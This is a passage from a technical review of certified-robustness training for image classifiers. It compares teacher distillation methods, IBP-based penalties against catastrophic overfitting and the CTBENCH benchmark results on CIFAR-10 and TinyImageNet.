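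The same idea works with small boxes, since SABR already computes interval bounds on the features inside the small box and its distillation term can reuse them. Over four runs at 2/255, a teacher raised SABR's standard accuracy from 79.38% to 81.22% and its certified accuracy from 63.54% to 64.33%, though the gain in certified accuracy is within the uncertainty. At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy did not improve (35.16% without a teacher and 35.11% with one), and neither did MTL-IBP's.

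Using a teacher increases training time by about 17% on CIFAR-10, including the teacher's own training, and by almost 70% on TinyImageNet. Verification at 2/255 took an estimated 30 hours instead of 20.

### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, compares the networks at their outputs. The softmax function turns each network's scores into class probabilities. If the teacher gives class i the probability pᵢ on the unperturbed image, and the student gives it qᵢ at the attack point, the loss is

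(1 − α) · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α · IBP loss.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the adversarial part uses the teacher's probabilities instead of the correct label, so only the IBP loss uses the correct label. Unlike CC-Dist, AD-CERT applies no interval bounds to the distillation term.

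The teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, change where the adversarial part of the loss is lowest. The slope of that part with respect to the student's score for class i is qᵢ − pᵢ, where qᵢ is the student's probability for the class and pᵢ is the teacher's. The slope is zero for every class when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the margin between classes i and j is then ln(pᵢ/pⱼ). If there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.8, the target margin is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the loss rises again if the margin grows beyond that.

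A hard label sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. The loss ln(1 + e^−m) then keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

This difference could matter for certification because a network can enlarge its margins by scaling up its last layer, which widens the interval bounds by the same factor. In the toy network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), the true margin is 1 and the IBP bound is −1. Doubling the last layer's weights changes these to 2 and −2. The hard-label adversarial loss falls from 0.313 to 0.127, while the IBP loss rises from 1.313 to 2.127 and the predictions stay the same. A soft label with a target margin of 1.39 removes most of the incentive to scale up the last layer.

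Melis and colleagues claim only that the finite target arguably makes the loss smoother, and they did not measure margins or test this explanation separately. The IBP part of AD-CERT still uses hard labels, so the full loss continues to reward larger certified margins. If the teacher gives a wrong class the higher probability, the soft label's target margin is negative, and the two parts of the loss push the margin in opposite directions.

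### Published results and a controlled rerun

In the published results, CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy and AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own code, with the same teachers and settings as AD-CERT, they got much lower certified accuracy. The table gives standard and certified accuracy for single networks.

| Setting | CC-Dist, published | AD-CERT, published | CC-Dist, rerun | AD-CERT, rerun |
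|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 79.21 / 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 53.49 / 35.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

AD-CERT leads by 0.31 to 0.48 points of certified accuracy in the published results and by 1.05 to 5.40 points in the rerun.

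The published CC-Dist networks resist AutoAttack slightly better than the AD-CERT networks, with accuracies under attack of 70.71% against 68.39% at 2/255 and 32.30% against 31.14% on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT's small lead in certified accuracy comes from having fewer undecided test images, 3.31% at 2/255 compared with 6.11% for CC-Dist. The two papers used different verifiers and time limits, which could account for part of this lead.

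The rerun produced networks that resist attacks about as well as the published ones but are much harder to verify. At 2/255, the retrained CC-Dist network has 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.74 points below the published one, but its certified accuracy is 4.80 points lower. On TinyImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy rose slightly while certified accuracy fell by 4.31 points.

Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist may regularise too strongly because it uses interval bounds in both the distillation term and the classification loss. The results do not fit this explanation well. Over-regularised networks have low standard accuracy and few undecided images, but the retrained CC-Dist networks have high standard accuracy and many undecided images.

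More convincingly, they also attribute the gap to the teacher, which is the main remaining difference because α and the penalty on large weights match the original CC-Dist settings. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. De Palma trained several candidate teachers for CC-Dist and kept the one that produced the best student, whereas the rerun mostly used ready-made PGD networks from the CTBENCH library.

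At 2/255 the two teachers are about equally accurate. De Palma's has 88.23% standard accuracy and 73.26% under AutoAttack, and Melis and colleagues' has 88.67% and 72.41%. If the teacher is responsible, the cause must be something these accuracies don't measure, possibly how tight the teacher's own bounds are. De Palma initialised the teachers with Shi and colleagues' scheme for keeping intervals narrow, and the verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for the TinyImageNet teacher. Melis and colleagues used an ordinary initialisation, and the verifier certified none of the first ten images for their teacher, though ten images are too few to establish a difference.

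They tested the effect of the teacher only at 8/255, where the gap was smallest. With the four teachers described earlier, certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81% for CC-Dist and from 35.21% to 35.84% for AD-CERT. The teacher therefore matters more for CC-Dist, but CC-Dist did not reach its published 35.52% with any of the four. Other settings probably contributed to the gap. On TinyImageNet, for example, the rerun attacked a box twice as wide as the one in the original CC-Dist recipe.

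The rerun is good evidence that AD-CERT works with a teacher and settings chosen for convenience, and that CC-Dist needs more careful tuning. It is weak evidence that AD-CERT would still lead by five points if both were well tuned. The published difference of about half a point is a more plausible estimate. De Palma released sample teachers with the code, so someone could test this by training both methods with them.

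The evidence for AD-CERT's advantage is stronger at 8/255. Over three runs in the common code, AD-CERT averaged 53.76% standard and 35.78% certified accuracy, compared with 53.73% and 34.68% for CC-Dist. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist averaged 35.05% certified accuracy, so the published 35.52% came from a fairly lucky run. But those six runs also averaged 55.18% standard accuracy, 1.42 points above AD-CERT.

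### Features or outputs

The two papers differ on where distillation works best. De Palma tried matching outputs instead of features and got 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255. Both are nearly a point below CC-Dist, possibly because matching features leaves the student free to learn a different last layer. Matching an earlier hidden layer was also worse, at 80.84% and 63.11%.

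That experiment, however, used a different loss from AD-CERT's. It matched the teacher's outputs to CC-IBP's mixed margins, which contain interval bounds, whereas AD-CERT matches them to the student's plain outputs at the attack point. Both results can hold if distilling outputs works well only without the bounds.

Even for features, the bounds seem to matter little. At 2/255, De Palma's full method, which uses the combined distance, got 81.55% standard and 64.60% certified accuracy. Using only the distance at the attack point gave 81.74% and 64.22%, and using only the distance on the unperturbed image gave 81.52% and 64.50%. The IBP upper bound alone did worse, at 79.84% and 63.93%. At 8/255, all the variants were within about 1.3 points of each other in standard accuracy and half a point in certified accuracy, so single runs are not enough to rank them.

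Melis and colleagues also tested a variant called RSLAD-CERT, which matches the teacher's probabilities on the unperturbed image as well as at the attack point. Compared with AD-CERT, it raised standard accuracy by 0.38 points on average and lowered certified accuracy by 0.60 points.

### Does the teacher have to be robust?

A teacher with ordinary training can also raise the student's standard accuracy. With such a teacher at 2/255, De Palma's student reached 81.48% standard accuracy, almost the same as with a robust teacher. But its certified accuracy was only 62.52%, compared with 64.60% with the robust teacher and 63.50% for CC-IBP without a teacher. At this radius, the teacher's robustness lets the student gain standard accuracy without becoming harder to certify.

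The teacher's robustness matters less at 8/255. Giving AD-CERT an ordinary teacher lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%, still above the 34.80% that CC-IBP reached in the same code. Some of AD-CERT's gain at this radius may come from soft labels rather than the teacher's robustness, although these are single runs that differ by about half a point.

A more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher, which had 47.18% standard accuracy, with a larger PreActResNet-18 that had 50.90% and was also more robust to attacks. The student's standard accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03%, and its certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. However, the larger teacher was trained for only 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100, so this result doesn't rule out gains from larger teachers.

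Giving the teacher the attacked image instead of the original lowered AD-CERT's standard accuracy by 1.90 points and its certified accuracy by 0.82 points at 8/255. It lowered CC-Dist's certified accuracy by about half a point at both radii. Even a robust teacher apparently provides better targets when given the original image.

### What transfers, and what IBP removes

The table gives the teacher's lead over CC-IBP in percentage points and how much of it the student recovered through distillation, based on six-run averages for CC-Dist.

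| Setting | Standard: teacher's lead | Standard: recovered | AutoAttack: teacher's lead | AutoAttack: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.40 | 1.76 (21%) | 4.23 | 1.59 (38%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 24.03 | 1.05 (4%) | 5.56 | 0.34 (6%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5.87 | 2.55 (43%) | 4.17 | 2.30 (55%) |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 13.89 | 2.21 (16%) | 8.59 | 1.60 (19%) |

Standard accuracy rises by the most percentage points in every setting. Empirical robustness rises almost as much at small radii, but the increase in certified accuracy is only about a third to three fifths of the increase in empirical robustness.

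AD-CERT, which uses its teacher differently, has higher certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP networks in CTBENCH, by 0.67 points at 2/255, 0.43 at 8/255 and 0.46 on TinyImageNet. Its standard accuracy is 0.39 points higher at 2/255 but 0.59 points lower at 8/255. On TinyImageNet it is 4.09 points higher, but Melis and colleagues also lowered α and enlarged the attack there.

The weak transfer at 8/255 is not because the student cannot learn from the teacher. Melis and colleagues trained students without any IBP loss, using a teacher with 78.95% standard accuracy and 42.48% under AutoAttack:

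| Training at 8/255 | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Match probabilities on the unperturbed image | 81.32 | 0.52 |
| Match features at the attack point | 78.95 | 37.49 |
| Match probabilities at the attack point | 77.08 | 41.64 |
| The same, plus the IBP loss (AD-CERT) | 53.49 | 36.46 |

In the first row, the student copies a robust teacher on ordinary images and gains almost none of its robustness, so the student has to train on attacked images. In the third row, the student keeps nearly all of the teacher's accuracy on both measures. Adding the IBP loss with α = 0.5 lowers standard accuracy by 23.59 points and empirical robustness by 5.18 points.

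At 2/255, where α is only 0.01, the corresponding losses are 9.43 and 5.24 points. A better teacher is therefore unlikely to help much at 8/255 as long as certification there requires so much weight on IBP. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits in this setting and suggests trying distillation with Lipschitz-constrained networks such as SortNet.

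## Does certified training help or hurt robustness against actual attacks?

At small radii, the evidence supports researchers' usual assumption that a network trained for certificates resists real attacks less well than an adversarially trained one. At large radii and on MNIST, several papers report the opposite. Most of the disagreement comes from how each paper trained its networks.

### Evidence that it hurts

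*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack to test adversarially trained networks and networks trained with four certified methods. Fast-IBP is Shi and colleagues' short-schedule version of IBP, and COAP trains on the DeepZ relaxation. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Setting | Adversarial | COAP | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
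|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 94.2 |

On TinyImageNet, certified training reduced empirical robustness by up to 20 points. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to over-regularisation caused by unstable ReLUs. In their experiments with COAP on synthetic data, increasing the perturbation radius or moving the classes closer together widened the gap to adversarial training and also produced more unstable ReLUs. But they could not change the number of unstable ReLUs while holding everything else fixed.

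This explanation fits COAP better than it fits interval bounds. Fast-IBP trails adversarial training by 9.8 points at 2/255 and by 7.9 points at 4/255, but leads by 2.3 points at 8/255. The training schedules on CIFAR-10 also differed, with 60 epochs for COAP, 150 for adversarial training, and 2,000 for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

### Results that point the other way

Gowal and colleagues had already found in 2018 that IBP could beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Against PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, their IBP network reached 34.77% accuracy and their PGD-trained network 24.95%. De Palma and colleagues swap the two figures when they review these results in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. This must be a mistake, because a verifier proved the IBP network robust on 32.04% of images, and no attack could have pushed its accuracy below that.

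Gowal and colleagues limited this claim to the network sizes they tried. Their largest IBP network kept 39.9% accuracy under attack, while the best PGD-trained network known at the time kept 47.04%, though under a weaker, 20-step attack. On ImageNet64 at 1/255, they used a wider residual network, and IBP did much worse than PGD training, with 9.12% accuracy under attack against 29.97%.

CTBENCH contains a more recent comparison, on CNN7. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods scored between 94.29% and 94.66% under attack, above PGD training's 93.83%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only SABR (36.11%) and MTL-IBP (36.02%) beat PGD training (35.93%), by 18 and 9 images out of 10,000. EDAC, the stronger adversarial method, beat every certified method in both settings, with 95.02% on MNIST and 42.48% on CIFAR-10.

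Mao and colleagues also attacked the two families differently, running AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and PGD plus the counterexample search of the MN-BaB verifier on the certified ones. They consider the second combination slightly stronger on certified networks, so using it probably did not inflate their measured robustness. At small radii, PGD training is clearly ahead whatever the attack, leading the best certified method by 4.72 points at 2/255 and by 4.67 points on TinyImageNet.

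### Schedule, depth and tuning

If adversarial training runs for too long, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones, which researchers call robust overfitting. CTBENCH trained its PGD network for 240 epochs, and Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200. In the teacher comparison described earlier, a CNN7 trained with PGD for only 30 epochs reached 42.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than six points above any certified network in CTBENCH. Comparisons on long schedules therefore favour certified training, whose interval bounds regularise the network strongly.

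Regularisation matters too. De Palma and colleagues point out that CTBENCH penalised the absolute size of the weights in its adversarial baselines, whereas adversarial training more often penalises their squares. With the squared penalty, they got 37.76% from CNN7 at 8/255 using an attack of only one step.

Depth hinders certified training because interval bounds widen from layer to layer. Before training, at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, the mean IBP loss is about 1.1 · 10⁴ for a five-layer network (CNN5), 8.7 · 10⁵ for CNN7 and 2.2 · 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet-18. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. Reducing the IBP loss close to that value constrains the weights of a deep network far more than those of a shallower one.

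Most certified networks are trained with settings that maximise certified accuracy. The expressive-loss networks published in 2023 used a mixing weight α of 0.5 at 8/255, and the best of them scores 36.50% under AutoAttack. De Palma and colleagues instead tuned the Exp-IBP loss for AutoAttack accuracy. They chose α = 0.005 and got 38.44%, averaged over five runs, but interval bounds could not certify any images for those networks.

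### Catastrophic overfitting

To save the time that PGD's repeated steps take, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full length:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM usually lands on a corner of the full box. Training on such points can cause an abrupt failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs while its accuracy on FGSM points stays high and often improves.

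It can happen when the loss bends between the image and the corner. Take an image at x = 0 with ε = 1 and the margin

m(x) = 2.5 − 3 · ReLU(x + 0.5) + 6 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The margin is 1 at the image (x = 0), falls to −0.5 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at x = 1. FGSM follows the slope at the image and jumps to x = 1, so it misses the adversarial example at x = 0.5. PGD with steps of 0.25, starting at the image, reaches it in two steps. Worse, FGSM training can lower its loss by increasing the weight of 6, which raises the margin at x = 1 but leaves it at −0.5 at x = 0.5.

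With interval bounds, by contrast, the first ReLU can reach 1.5 over [−1, 1] and the second can be 0, so the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 3 · 1.5 = −2. The weight 6 does not appear in this bound, so training with an IBP loss can improve the bound only by raising the constant or reducing the weight 3. Once that weight is below 2.5, the adversarial example is gone.

Earlier research had linked catastrophic overfitting to a loss that is far from linear inside the box. De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained with more attack steps, which tend to be more linear, also have lower IBP losses. For CNN7 at 24/255, the IBP loss was 3.3 · 10⁶ after one-step training, 2.1 · 10⁵ with five PGD steps (PGD-5) and 2.6 · 10⁴ with ten (PGD-10). They therefore tested whether penalising the bounds directly could prevent catastrophic overfitting in one-step training.

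### ForwAbs, a penalty without interval bounds

The two network evaluations that an IBP loss requires are a lot when the attack itself has only one step. De Palma and colleagues designed a simpler penalty, ForwAbs, that needs one. It starts with the width of the full box and multiplies it by the absolute weights of each layer in turn:

δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|**1**, δₖ = |Wₖ|δₖ₋₁,

where **1** is a vector of ones. The training loss is the adversarial loss plus λ times the sum of the entries of δₙ, the widths at the last layer. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the box ratio.

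ForwAbs treats every ReLU as if it were on throughout the box. In the toy network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), both ReLUs are on, so the penalty uses a width of 4, the same as the width of the IBP interval [−1, 3]. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), IBP gives [0, 2], a width of 2, but ForwAbs still gives 4 because it counts the half of each interval that the ReLU cuts off. The ForwAbs width is never smaller than the IBP width. It also depends only on the weights (and on batch normalisation, where the network uses it), so it is no smaller for images on which most ReLUs are off.

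On PreActResNet-18, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss to about the same level as MTL-IBP. A strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not do this, so the effect comes from multiplying the layers together, not just from small weights. On the same network, ForwAbs made one-step training only a little slower, while MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP took slightly less time than PGD-5.

However, λ is hard to set. Because the widths grow so fast with depth, the best values ranged from about 10⁻²⁴ on PreActResNet-18 to 10⁻⁸ on CNN5. An initial search on CNN5 covered only large values and led to λ = 10, which gave high IBP accuracy but poor resistance to attacks.

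### Results on a deep network

De Palma and colleagues first combined plain FGSM with each of three penalties, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs, and trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Without a penalty, robustness to PGD collapsed about halfway through training at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and had vanished by the third epoch at 24/255. All three penalties prevented the collapse at both radii. At 8/255, Exp-IBP prevented it only by forcing the IBP loss extremely low, which left the network less robust than with the other two penalties, but at 24/255 Exp-IBP gave the most robust network. They chose the penalty strengths using the test images, so the experiment shows that the penalties can prevent the collapse but is weak evidence for the exact accuracies.

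A more realistic test used N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to 2ε per coordinate before the step. The noise prevents catastrophic overfitting at moderate radii without extra computation, but it fails to do so on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and 24/255. All three penalties prevented catastrophic overfitting at both of these radii. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255 for two of the penalties and for PGD training, averaged over five runs.

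| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 13.67 | 12.92 | 12.39 | 15.83 |
| CNN7 | 14.50 | 14.98 | 13.29 | 16.03 |
| CNN5 | 15.26 | 14.36 | 12.94 | 15.28 |

Both methods beat PGD-5 on all three networks, though on PreActResNet-18 the lead is about as large as the variation between runs. Only Exp-IBP on CNN5 matches PGD-10. These accuracies are also very low. A network that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

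Certified training did worse in other settings. PreActResNet-18 lost a lot of empirical robustness at 12/255 when the penalties were tuned for 24/255, although separate tuning would reduce this loss. On CIFAR-100, the penalties prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above but lowered average robustness at smaller radii. ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity directly, was clearly better at every radius on this dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, N-FGSM did not collapse. ForwAbs helped slightly, but MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255.

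Another remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights from before the collapse. With weights selected this way, N-FGSM reached 12.80% accuracy under AutoAttack on held-out CIFAR-10 images at 20/255, compared with 15.88% for the final Exp-IBP network. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, it reached 4.34%, higher than Exp-IBP (3.74%) and ForwAbs (4.14%).

### Why MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP differ on deep networks

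MTL-IBP's weighted sum and Exp-IBP's product of powers work about equally well on CNN7 with the usual initialisation and a slow increase in ε. On PreActResNet-18, however, the IBP loss can start above 10¹⁶, and a weighted sum cannot handle such a range.

MTL-IBP was trained with α = 10⁻⁸ at 24/255. With this value, an IBP loss of 2.2 · 10¹⁶ adds 2.2 · 10⁸ to the total loss, far more than the adversarial loss does. Once the IBP loss has fallen to 1,000, it adds only 0.00001 and has practically no effect. A larger α would make the IBP loss affect training for longer, but it would also make the start of training even less stable.

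Exp-IBP includes the IBP loss as the factor L_IBP^α. With α = 0.02, the value chosen for the same experiment, this factor is 2.12 when the IBP loss is 2.2 · 10¹⁶ and 1.15 when it is 1,000. Halving the IBP loss lowers the total loss by about 1.4%, whether the bounds are enormous or nearly tight. The pressure to tighten the bounds therefore stays steady throughout training, which may also be why Exp-IBP tends to push them all the way down.

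De Palma and colleagues confirmed the difference by tuning the losses for IBP certificates at 8/255. Exp-IBP certified almost 20% of the validation images on PreActResNet-18, and its training IBP loss fell from over 10¹⁷ to 2.67 between the first and second epochs. The lowest losses for the other methods were 9.89 for MTL-IBP, 24.06 for CC-IBP and 69.09 for SABR, and none of the three certified a meaningful share of images. Reaching even these losses required gradually raising α and the radius of the bounds during training. Pure IBP training failed altogether because of numerical errors.

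### Shallower networks and longer training

Certified training achieves its strongest results on CNN7 with a 160-epoch schedule from the certified training literature. For this setup, De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP and ForwAbs separately for each setting, except for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where they reused the values for 24/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
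|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 | 29.07 / 0.02 |
| PGD-5 | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 | 28.53 / 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 | 23.56 / 6.15 |
| ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 | 16.85 / 4.31 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 | 6.85 / 3.25 |
| IBP | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 | 7.29 / 3.78 |

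On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP beats PGD-5 at every radius. At 24/255, pure IBP, which uses no attack, beats PGD-10 by 1.59 points, more than the uncertainty between runs. Its 0.59-point lead at 16/255 is within that uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, both forms of PGD training beat certified training.

At the large radius of 24/255, IBP is 1.59 points more robust than PGD-10, but its standard accuracy is 16.48 points lower and it misclassifies three quarters of the unperturbed images. At 8/255, Exp-IBP gains a small but consistent 0.68 points of robustness over N-FGSM and loses hardly any standard accuracy. It is still less robust than PGD-10, and further behind PGD training on a shorter schedule.

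The penalty can also improve robustness when training uses a stronger attack. At 24/255, adding Exp-IBP to PGD-5 training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.47% to 16.45%, so the penalty does more than prevent catastrophic overfitting. However, standard accuracy fell from 49.31% to 27.32%.

Catastrophic overfitting is also relevant to older certified training results. Most of the expressive-loss networks of 2023 were trained with a one-step attack, and De Palma and colleagues retrained CNN7 with that attack but no IBP term. AutoAttack accuracy was 0.00% on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the best published networks with the IBP term reach 94.02% and 36.50%. In these settings, the IBP loss made the weak attack usable. On TinyImageNet, accuracy did not collapse, and the network trained without the IBP term scored slightly higher than the one trained with it (28.92% versus 28.46%).

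### Do the two objectives conflict?

Certified and empirical robustness do not conflict by definition, since every certified image also resists every attack. Jovanović and colleagues found that PGD training also raises certified accuracy, and adding a small IBP term, as in Exp-IBP, can raise empirical robustness.

For a network of fixed size, whether certified accuracy conflicts with robustness to attacks depends on how much weight the bounds get. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, the two agree. Pure IBP gives CNN7 the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the methods in the table and a certified accuracy of 16.56%, although the resulting classifier is poor. At 8/255, raising α from 0 to 0.005 improves robustness to attacks, but raising it to 1 lowers robustness by nine points. On CIFAR-100, even a small increase in α may not improve robustness, and De Palma and colleagues suspect that their networks are too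 small to keep tight bounds there without losing robustness.

At 8/255 on CNN7, tuning for certification lowers empirical robustness only slightly. The best expressive-loss network tuned for certification is 1.94 points less robust than Exp-IBP tuned for AutoAttack. The two networks differ by about 22 points in standard accuracy.

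## How much of the reported progress survives fair comparison?

Researchers in certified training used to train their new method and copy the scores of earlier methods from the original papers, because retraining and verifying every competitor takes weeks of computing. Mao and colleagues point out that the copied scores came from different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. They add that researchers often tuned the older methods too little and reported only the best of three random seeds.

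SABR's lead over IBP at 8/255, for example, was 0.16 points of certified accuracy, and it disappeared when the same verifier checked both networks.

### One codebase for every method

Mao and colleagues put six certified methods into one library, CTBENCH, with the same network (CNN7), initialisation and verifier. On CIFAR-10, every method trained for 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255. The loss has the same form throughout:

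(1 − w) · ordinary loss + w · robust loss + regularisation.

The methods differ in their robust loss. Mao and colleagues searched over w, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and a few settings specific to each method.

CTBENCH also corrects an error in how earlier code used batch normalisation. Some implementations took the mean and spread from the current batch for the ordinary loss and from a running average for the attack. The two parts of the loss were then computed on slightly different networks, so they could not be combined properly. CTBENCH sets the mean and spread once per batch.

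The effects of better code and better tuning are hard to separate. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so most of the gain there came from tuning.

The effect was larger on CNN5, a smaller network. With the code of De Palma and colleagues, IBP certified 81.81% of images and MTL-IBP 91.45%. With CTBENCH, IBP certified 92.88% and MTL-IBP 92.49%. The newer method, MTL-IBP, went from leading by 9.64 points to trailing by 0.39. The settings were tuned on CNN7, so the first comparison may mostly reflect how badly IBP's settings carried over to CNN5.

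### A large advantage at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The averages come from three seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Method | 2/255: published | 2/255: CTBENCH | 2/255: average | 8/255: published | 8/255: CTBENCH | 8/255: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 | 55.99 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
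| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 57.11 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 33.38 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 62.84 | 63.61 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 35.13 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 61.56 | 61.27 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 35.10 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 62.98 | 64.21 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 34.65 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 | 64.41 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.39 to 8.42 points. The remaining lead is far larger than the variation between seeds, so most of the reported progress at this radius is real. The order of the three best methods is much less certain, because their averages differ by only 0.38 points.

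At 8/255, the certified accuracies of IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP on CTBENCH are within 0.16 points, a difference of 16 test images. STAPS ranks fifth in the single runs but first in the averages. Adding the smallest weight penalty that Mao and colleagues tried lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%, nearly six times the spread between the four methods. The newer methods still have higher standard accuracy, with 54.28% for MTL-IBP compared with 48.51% for IBP.

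The six networks also certify mostly the same images. At 8/255, all six certified 2,268 of the 10,000 test images, and 5,206 were certified by none. Mao and colleagues calculate that if the networks failed independently, those counts would be 18 and 766. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, which may be why replacing one method with another changes so little.

The ranking at 2/255 depends on using a strong verifier. With only the linear bounds of CROWN-IBP, the IBP network certifies 54.57% of images and the MTL-IBP network certifies 23.31%. The choice of branch-and-bound verifier hardly matters. Mao and colleagues compared two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, and the two gave different results on 15 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255.

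### From single networks to Pareto fronts

CTBENCH represents each method by one network, chosen for its certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP gained 1.17 points of certified accuracy over its published result but lost 1.29 points of standard accuracy. STAPS gained 1.23 points and lost 2.71. These networks may be better trained, or they may just trade more standard accuracy for certified accuracy.

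Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of networks. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network of that method dominates, so moving along the front raises one accuracy only by lowering the other.

They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which training settings are likely to extend the front. They ran 300 training trials for each method and benchmark, 100 from each of three seeds, and tuned everything together, including the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius and the mix of attack and bounds. To avoid wasting trials on extreme networks, they set targets of at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255, with lower targets for the other settings. They then certified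 the best networks with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The next table gives standard and certified accuracy at both ends of each front and at one point in between. Kaulen and colleagues list only two networks for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet.

| Setting | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
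| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
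| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

### SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii

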